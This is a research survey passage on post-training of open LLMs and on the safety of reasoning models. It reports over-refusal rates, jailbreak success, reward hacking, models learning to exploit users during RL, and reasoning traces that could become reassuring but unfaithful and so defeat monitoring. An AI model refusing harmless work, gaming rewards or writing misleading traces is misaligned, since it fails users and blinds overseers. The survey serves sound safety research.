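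Over-refusal was by far the largest regression. Xu and colleagues measured it on the hard subset of OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. At 8B, the refusal rate rose from 3.6% after SFT to 7.6% after RL, 79.0% after DPO and 81.5% after the charter stage. At 70B, it rose from 2.9% to 24.7% and then 67.6%.

Some of these requests deserve a refusal, so 81.5% isn't the rate of mistaken refusals. The rise is still too large to dismiss. If most of the requests are harmless, as the set's makers intended, a model that refused only the ones it should would refuse fewer than half.

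The 8B model learned to refuse even though its DPO judge scored only helpfulness. The prompt set included safety requests, and the judge probably preferred refusals for some of them. The model may then have generalized those refusals to any request that looked similar. Xu and colleagues don't report a run without the safety prompts, which would test this explanation.

Despite its added caution, the finished 8B model is still vulnerable to jailbreaks. On HarmBench, direct harmful requests succeed only 1.3% of the time, but jailbreaks written by people succeed 31.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues give no HarmBench scores for the earlier stages, so we don't know how much safety improved as refusals increased. Someone else could measure this, because the RL and DPO checkpoints are public.

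### The charter and SDPO

The Apertus charter is a published statement of the principles that should guide the model's behavior. Publishing it lets a developer who disagrees with a principle see what to change and retrain the model. The 8B model's last stage, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), trains it to follow the charter more closely:

1. The model answers a request.
2. A judge model reads the answer and the charter, and writes feedback on how the answer could follow the charter better.
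3. The team adds the feedback to the request and has the same model recalculate the probability of every token in its original answer.
4. Training moves the model, which now sees only the original request, towards those new probabilities.

The teacher is thus the same model with better information. Suppose a user asks whether to report a colleague, and the model begins its answer with "Definitely", a word it had given a probability of 0.60. Given feedback that the answer should weigh the considerations first, the teacher might give that word a probability of 0.15, and training then makes the model less likely to open so abruptly. The loss covers the 64 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together.

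The stage was small, with 117 steps on safety prompts that took two hours on 32 nodes. It raised charter alignment by 9.9 points and AlpacaEval by 10.0. DPO had already raised charter alignment by 22.5 points without using the charter, so a good part of what the charter test measures is apparently general answer quality.

The AlpacaEval gain is weak evidence of broadly better answers, because Arena-Hard v0.1 rose by only 0.2 points in the same stage with the same judge. With thinking off, MATH fell by 3.2 points, and a test of tool use fell by 4.7.

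The model's win rate on charter alignment was 73.2% when it wrote its own feedback and 67.4% when Qwen wrote it. But self-written feedback lowered mathematics scores by about 3%, so the team chose Qwen as the judge.

At 70B, early SDPO runs damaged the model's mathematical ability so badly that the team released the DPO checkpoint instead. After the release, the team traced the damage to inconsistent tokenizer settings between the DPO and SDPO runs. With the settings corrected, SDPO raised charter alignment by 2.4%, lowered chat scores by 1.2%, and left most other abilities unchanged. When other developers report that alignment reduced a model's abilities but haven't found out why, the cause may sometimes be a similar software fault.

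### Thinking on and off

DPO and SDPO both trained the model with thinking off, but much of the improvement carried over to thinking mode. DPO raised the average score in that mode by 4.2 points at 8B and 6.6 at 70B. During SDPO, the MATH score fell with thinking off but rose by a point with thinking on, so the model probably became less thorough in its direct answers without losing its skill at math.

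On HumanEval, a programming test, the 8B model stayed between 83 and 86 throughout with thinking off. With thinking on, its score fell from 51.4 after SFT to 38.0 after RL, 32.6 after DPO and 26.2 after SDPO. Scores on MBPP, a similar test, rose slightly over the same stages, which suggests the problem was more the form of the answers than programming ability. Xu and colleagues don't explain the drop.

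With thinking on, the finished 8B model follows instructions better, scoring 44.3 on IFBench rather than 35.3. But the stage-by-stage scores with thinking on cover only knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and multilingual tests. They don't show whether DPO increased the model's helpfulness or its tendency to refuse as much as it did with thinking off.

### Solar Open's two phases

Solar Open has 102 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. In *Solar Open Technical Report*, Park, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) divide its RL into phases by purpose. Phase A covers reasoning, with about 200,000 prompts in science, mathematics, code and simulated tool use. Its rewards include verified answers and program execution, but also softer scores for things like coding style, so even in this phase the rewards aren't all verifiable.

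Phase B is iterative DPO. The model writes new responses in each cycle, the developers score them, and training starts again from the updated model. Upstage could keep the scoring separate for each kind of data:

- Preference pairs cover science explanations, creative writing and conversation, with rewards estimated by a model.
- Safety scenarios cover 38 categories of risk. The reward favors an appropriate refusal or a "safe completion", depending on the request.
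- Other examples penalize repetition, language errors and bad formatting.
- A Korean set covers sensitive historical and social subjects.
- Agentic examples train the model to correct itself.

A safe completion avoids the harmful part of a request but still gives the user something useful. If a user asks for a story in which self-harm solves a character's problems, the model suggests a story in which the character seeks help, and lists crisis lines. To prevent over-refusal, Upstage also trained the model on harmless requests that look unsafe, such as questions about historical atrocities.

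Phase B protects reasoning in two main ways. The frozen copy in the DPO loss discourages the model from drifting, and the data keeps a subset of phase A's problems. Upstage also limited exploration more than in phase A. Apertus used a frozen copy in its DPO loss too, and its DPO prompts included mathematics and code.

The finished Solar Open model scores 74.8 on Arena-Hard v2, 84.3 on AIME 2025 and 88.0 on IFEval. *Solar Open Technical Report* contains no scores from between the two RL phases, so readers cannot measure what phase B changed. Upstage says that its two-phase RL emphasized preference alignment over aggressive expansion of reasoning, and that this helped shape the final profile. GLM-4.5-Air, a model of similar size, scores lower on Arena-Hard v2 (62.5), which fits that account, but it also scores slightly lower on AIME 2025 (82.7). Solar Open's training data and base model could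 explain as much of these differences as phase B does.

### Rufus-Air: an open reward model at the end

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the base version of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, and adds eight training stages: SFT, reasoning RL, coding RL, instruction-following RL, three kinds of agentic RL, and RLHF. The researchers order the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit the reward, from answer checks and tests, which are the hardest to exploit, to the reward model used in RLHF. Starting RLHF late leaves less time for reward hacking, but the researchers point out that it doesn't protect earlier skills, because RLHF changes the same weights.

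The team used RLHF to address two problems. Final answers had grown longer during SFT and RL without becoming more useful, and no earlier stage had checked them for harmful or incoherent content. The team used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and collected no new human judgments.

#### Noisy scores and long answers

The reward model's scores are unbounded and have no fixed zero, and a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. The preferred responses in three public datasets averaged 17.1, 9.6 and −4.2, but these averages can't be used to rank the datasets because the scores are meaningful only for comparing responses to the same request. GRPO suits such scores because it subtracts the group's mean, which removes any offset shared by all the responses.

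That doesn't remove the noise, which the team reduced mainly through its choice of prompts. Instruction-following and agentic prompts were too complex for the reward model to judge. On HelpSteer3, a set of varied, difficult requests, the reward rose slowly while science reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team settled on 75,815 simpler prompts from HH-RLHF, an older collection about helpfulness and harmlessness. The unfiltered set had damaged coding and instruction following, so the team first removed examples with missing or degenerate responses.

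Rufus-Air applied a linear length penalty to answers over a limit, but only when their raw score was positive. One likely reason is that a penalty that shrinks scores towards zero would raise the score of a bad long answer. The drawback is that long answers with negative scores lose nothing for their length. Even the preferred responses in HH-RLHF averaged below zero, although Rufus-Air's answers probably scored higher.

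A controlled test from the search stage also bears on the noise problem. GRPO's division by the standard deviation lets small differences in reward count as much as large ones. When Chang and colleagues removed it, scores on held-out search questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 during training, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 with the division. This supports DeepSeek-V3.2's decision to drop the division, at least for noisy rewards. The comparison covered only search tasks, so it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in RLHF.

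#### Why RL instead of DPO

Chang and colleagues chose RL because it scores answers that the current model writes, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset. They didn't train a DPO version for comparison. In the Apertus experiment, online DPO, which also uses the current model's answers, did far better than offline DPO on IFEval. That result supports their reason but not necessarily their choice of RL. Using the current model's answers may matter more than whether the algorithm is DPO or GRPO.

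#### What RLHF changed

An earlier RL stage for instruction following had already raised IFBench from 63.8 to 77.8 and Multi-Challenge from 31.1 to 55.8. RLHF then raised Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. In the RLHF run's own evaluations, AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.8, AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0, and IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7. Between the search checkpoint and the finished model, the search test Seal-0 fell from 54.0 to 51.4, while the two other search tests barely changed.

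Creative writing remained a weakness. Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, from the same base model, scores 60.3 on creative writing. Chang and colleagues published no Arena-Hard scores from before the search stage, so it's unclear whether the long series of RL stages damaged creative writing or SFT never made it strong. They also checked the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard v2's prompts during training. If those checks influenced which checkpoint they released, the benchmark is a less independent measure of the result.

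### Comparing the gains and the costs

The models started from very different levels, so the table below also gives each gain as a share of the distance to 100.

| Stage | Test | Before | Gain | Share of gap closed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, DPO | Arena-Hard v0.1 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 17% | GPT-4.1 |
| Apertus 70B, DPO | Arena-Hard v0.1 | 27.4 | 38.8 | 53% | GPT-4.1 |
| Rufus-Air, RLHF | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 6.0 | 35% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
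| Rufus-Air, RLHF | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 14.4 | 23% | Claude Sonnet 4 |

R1's final stage closed 68% of the gap on Arena-Hard, more than any of these stages. But the percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the test versions, judges and models all differ. The judge alone can change a score considerably. The finished Apertus 70B model scores 59.4 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as judge and 67.2 in the team's release evaluation, which used a Llama model. Scores also depend on the opponent. Rufus-Air's win rates are against GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model, so its 89.1 on Arena-Hard v2 can't be compared with Apertus 70B's 7.8.

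The comparison within Apertus is more reliable because it uses the same test and judge. But the 70B model had an extra offline DPO stage, so we can't attribute its larger gain to size alone.

None of the measured stages caused a general collapse in mathematics. Rufus-Air lost about a point on one year's AIME, less than one problem is worth, and Apertus improved during DPO. Qwen3-32B lost more, 2.4 points on AIME, but Apertus started from lower scores and Rufus-Air's RLHF lasted only about 29 iterations.

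Over-refusal is the side effect that would most change a user's experience, and only Apertus measured it by stage. Upstage trained Solar Open specifically to avoid it, and one aim of Rufus-Air's RLHF was harmless answers. Neither project published a refusal test, so a jump in over-refusal like Apertus 8B's, from 7.6% to 79.0%, would not have shown up in their scores.

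## Safety of reasoning models before and after safety training

Apertus 1.5's developers measured refusals after every training stage and reported that the model began refusing far more requests during preference training. DeepSeek used a safety reward model in R1's final stage but published safety scores only for the finished model. The rest of the evidence comes from independent tests of R1 and from smaller experiments in which researchers added safety training to a model that could already reason.

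### DeepSeek's evaluation of R1

DeepSeek tested R1 both alone and with the external risk-control system from its chat service, which isn't included with R1's downloadable weights. The system checks each user message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 along with eleven safety standards, and the service uses V3's judgment to decide whether to retract the response.

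*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 averaged 85.9% and V3 averaged 91.5% on six public safety benchmarks without risk control, compared with 92.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5% on five of the six. On the sixth, HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, R1 gave safe responses only 35.0% of the time without risk control and 89.3% with it. V3 scored 67.0% without risk control. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics.

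DeepSeek also wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of risk. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks. The table gives percentages of all responses.

| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 |
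| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 |

DeepSeek concludes that R1 without external filters is moderately safe, about the same as GPT-4o. That seems fair for direct questions, and the two models also scored similarly in a test across 50 languages (74.2% for R1 and 75.2% for GPT-4o). But under jailbreaks, R1 without filters was unsafe almost three times as often as GPT-4o. This comparison is somewhat unfair to R1 because GPT-4o's scores include any external filters OpenAI runs, but V3 also did far better than R1 without such filters.

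Without risk control, 28.9% of R1's responses to questions about illegal behavior were unsafe, compared with 17.3% of V3's. With risk control, R1's rate was 6.6%. DeepSeek says that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well, which fits only the results with risk control.

The gap between V3 and R1 doesn't measure the effect of reasoning RL alone, because the rest of their post-training also differed.

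### Independent tests of R1

Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 and V3 200 requests from HarmBench and used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. It flagged 30.0% of R1's responses as harmful and 18.0% of V3's. The six categories they tested didn't include copyright, so requests for song lyrics can't explain this gap. The largest difference was in requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, where 46.4% of R1's responses and 3.6% of V3's were flagged. Those percentages correspond to 13 and 1 of 28 requests, so this category would account for half of R1's additional harmful responses.

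In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and its distilled models on two sets of harmful prompts. R1 responded safely to 84.7% of the direct requests in StrongReject and 62.8% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. The distilled models scored lower on StrongReject, from 19.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.3% at 70 billion. They conclude that safety improves with size. But R1 was also the only one of these models to go through DeepSeek's final RL stage, which included a safety reward. That stage could explain much of R1's lead over the 70-billion-parameter model.

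These rates are approximate. When Jiang and colleagues compared Llama-Guard's verdicts with human labels, they agreed 88.2% of the time.

### Whether reasoning training weakens earlier safety training

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can refuse fewer of them after it is trained to reason. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it. On 1,000 harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes how this can happen without hostile prompting. Training on harmless reasoning problems makes a model generally more compliant, and the model can then describe a harmful request in its reasoning as less harmful than it is.

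However, s1.1-32B learned to reason through SFT on worked solutions, not through RL. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on five sets of harmful prompts. RL with verifiable rewards lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points on average, while SFT raised it by 24.8.

The average makes RL look slightly better than it was. The fall came from two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in the largest set before any RL. Models with earlier safety training are more relevant here. The table shows four models' results on that set of 1,000 prompts.

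| Model | Reasoning training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 9.9% |
| Cho and colleagues' RL model | Mathematics RL | 15.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B | SFT | 27.5% |
| s1.1-32B | SFT | 50.3% |

All three reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The rise of 5.8 points after RL is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real, though the same model showed almost no overall change on the four smaller sets. RL seems to have reduced safety somewhat, but much less than SFT did. The RL runs used early stopping, so they don't show the effect of a run as long as R1-Zero's.

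Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little damage. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of RL reweights the model's possible lines of reasoning by how often they succeed:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(success rate / β)

If safe and unsafe lines of reasoning are equally likely to succeed, training gives both the same weight on average, and the share of safe responses stays the same. If unsafe ones succeed more often, that share falls. This argument treats each request separately, but training a real model on mathematics can also change how it handles harmful requests.

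RL can also do more damage if the environment rewards harm. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that in one environment, two 7-billion-parameter base models learned to exploit users, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no such behavior. The paper suggests that earlier safety training may help because RL can only reinforce what a model already writes, and a model that almost never responds harmfully has little harmful behavior to reinforce. But the direction of the effect depended on the environment's design, so earlier safety training isn't a dependable safeguard.

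R1's training started from a base model, so there was no earlier safety training for reasoning RL to weaken, and the model's safe behavior had to come from the later stages.

### What it costs to restore safety

Huang and colleagues next tried to restore s1.1-32B's safety using SFT on 1,000 harmful requests. In one version, called DirectRefusal, every response had the same short trace followed by a refusal. The other version used examples with long reasoning traces from SafeChain, the dataset built by Jiang and colleagues.

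| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 |
| With DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 |
| With SafeChain examples | 30.8% | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then did worse on all three reasoning tests than it had before it learned to reason. The SafeChain examples lowered reasoning scores by about 7 points on average and removed only half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning skill the safety tax.

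Jiang and colleagues had found a much smaller trade-off when they trained R1-7B, a distilled version of R1, on the full SafeChain dataset. They compared this with training on the same 40,000 requests answered by GPT-3.5, which doesn't write a reasoning trace.

| Model | Safe on StrongReject | Safe on WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 36.4% | 49.6% | 83.4 | 39.3 |
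| With GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 79.4 | 14.5 |
| With SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 83.6 | 39.6 |

In both projects, short answers improved safety more but also reduced reasoning skill more. The results differ on whether SafeChain reduces reasoning skill at all, probably because the projects used it differently. Huang and colleagues took only harmful requests from it, whereas more than half of the full dataset is harmless requests, which give the model practice at being helpful. The responses also came from R1-70B, which learned from the same data as R1-7B and so writes in a similar way.

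Another result from Huang and colleagues supports the second explanation. When they trained DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model on their SafeChain examples, its GPQA score fell by only one point, or two questions, but its rate of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

All of these starting models had learned to reason from SFT, so the safety tax could be larger or smaller for a model trained with reasoning RL, such as Dev2.

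### Why short refusals can cost more

DirectRefusal trains a model on the same few words of reasoning a thousand times in each of five passes. The model can fit those examples by learning to stop reasoning early on every request, because the data contains no mathematics problems on which stopping early would be a mistake. Refusals with full reasoning traces teach the model to decline without cutting its reasoning short.

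*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety training with shorter traces gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. Trace length may matter less than how much the training examples differ from what the model would write itself.

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses that distance as a KL divergence. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with refusal A 15% of the time, refusal B 5% of the time, and an unsafe response the other 80%. Training it to always refuse must move it by at least −log(0.20), or 1.61. It moves by exactly that much if it keeps its three-to-one ratio of A to B. If it instead learns to match a teacher that writes A 10% of the time and B 90%, the distance rises to 2.56. The additional 0.95 doesn't make the model any safer and might disturb other skills.

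Training a model on its own refusals could avoid this additional change, but an unsafe model writes few of them. Lee and colleagues therefore tell a frozen copy of the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse. They keep the responses that Llama-Guard classifies as safe, remove the added instruction, and fine-tune the model on them. The copy answers harmless requests normally. The added instruction may change which refusals the model writes, so they don't perfectly match the ones it would write without it.

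The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B. Harmful responses are averaged over three tests, over-refusal is the share of harmless requests the model refused, and reasoning scores are averaged over four benchmarks. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples written by a larger model.

| Training data | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.9 |
| DirectRefusal | 26.7% | 61.6% | 64.0 |
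| SafeChain | 49.6% | 1.6% | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 | 30.6% | 10.8% | 65.0 |
| The model's own responses | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.4 |

Training Qwen3 on its own responses improved safety the most, with little loss in reasoning or increase in over-refusal. Training it on SafeChain made it slightly less safe and reduced its reasoning score the most. Qwen3 was already fairly cautious with direct requests, and SafeChain's responses came from a less cautious model.

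DirectRefusal lowered reasoning scores by less than one point here, compared with 31 points for s1.1-32B. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, whereas Huang and colleagues trained the whole model at a higher learning rate. The safety tax may therefore depend as much on how aggressively developers train as on the examples they use. The main drawback of DirectRefusal in this experiment was over-refusal, which Huang and colleagues didn't measure. Over-refusal fell from 83.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 32.0% at 4 billion.

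### Safety training with RL

A developer can also protect reasoning by training on safety and reasoning together. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, do this with RL after a short SFT stage. At each step they calculate one update that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, they remove the part of the safety update that works against reasoning:

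new safety update = s − (s · r / ‖r‖²) × r

In two dimensions, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−0.5, 1), the new safety update is (0, 1), which still improves safety but no longer works against reasoning. Sun and colleagues report better safety, less over-refusal and no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

The protection applies only to small updates and to skills that appear in the reasoning data. Sun and colleagues also favor reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety update, so that they remove less of the update. This could leave out the problems on which safety training is most likely to harm performance. Testing the model on kinds of reasoning absent from the training data would show whether that happens.

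Safety training can also use SFT instead of RL. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) reports strong safety results from SFT on 1,000 examples that change how the model organizes its reasoning. The paper attributes unsafe responses to that organization, not to missing knowledge. Consistent with this explanation, when Jiang and colleagues forced R1-7B to skip its reasoning trace, its share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7% without any training. The model could already refuse, but its reasoning usually led to unsafe responses. If safety training mostly has to restore the habit of refusing, that would help explain why 1,000 examples can be enough.

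These methods work best on obviously harmful requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of R1-7B. Both responded safely to every direct harmful request, but when they had to infer the harmful purpose from separate pieces of text, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) also describes unsafe responses to difficult prompts as an unsolved problem.

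### Whether to score the trace

R1's HarmBench score depends heavily on whether the judge sees its reasoning trace. In DeepSeek's tests without risk control, R1 was safe 58.0% of the time when the judge saw only the answer and 35.0% when it also saw the trace. R1 often writes something harmful while reasoning and then leaves it out of the answer, but users can still read it in the trace.

Unsafe answers tend to follow unsafe reasoning traces. Jiang and colleagues scored traces and answers separately for R1 and its distilled models. On StrongReject, 61% of responses with an unsafe trace also had an unsafe answer, compared with 4% of those with a safe trace. This doesn't prove that making the trace safer would make the answer safer, because a difficult request could make both unsafe.

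Training with separate scores for the reasoning trace and the final answer can make both safer. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) reports that R1-7B trained this way produced unsafe traces 7.0% of the time and unsafe answers 1.1% of the time, compared with 29.0% and 10.7% with STAR-1. Sun and colleagues use four rewards, all scored by a judge model: assessing the request's safety in the trace, avoiding harmful content throughout, keeping the trace and answer consistent, and giving useful advice.

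Rewarding safe traces has risks. A model may need to discuss a danger to recognize it, and a crude judge could penalize that discussion. The model could also learn to write reassuring but unfaithful traces, which would be less useful for monitoring. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to encourage real attention to safety by giving a higher reward when the model recognizes harmful intent early in its trace and no reward when it never does. But a model could learn to open with a warning just to get the reward.

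Developers should report separate safety scores for the reasoning trace and the answer, whether or not they train on both. The case for scoring the trace during training is strongest when users can read it. If a developer hides the trace and uses it to monitor the model, it may be better to reward only the answer, so that the trace remains an independent source of evidence.
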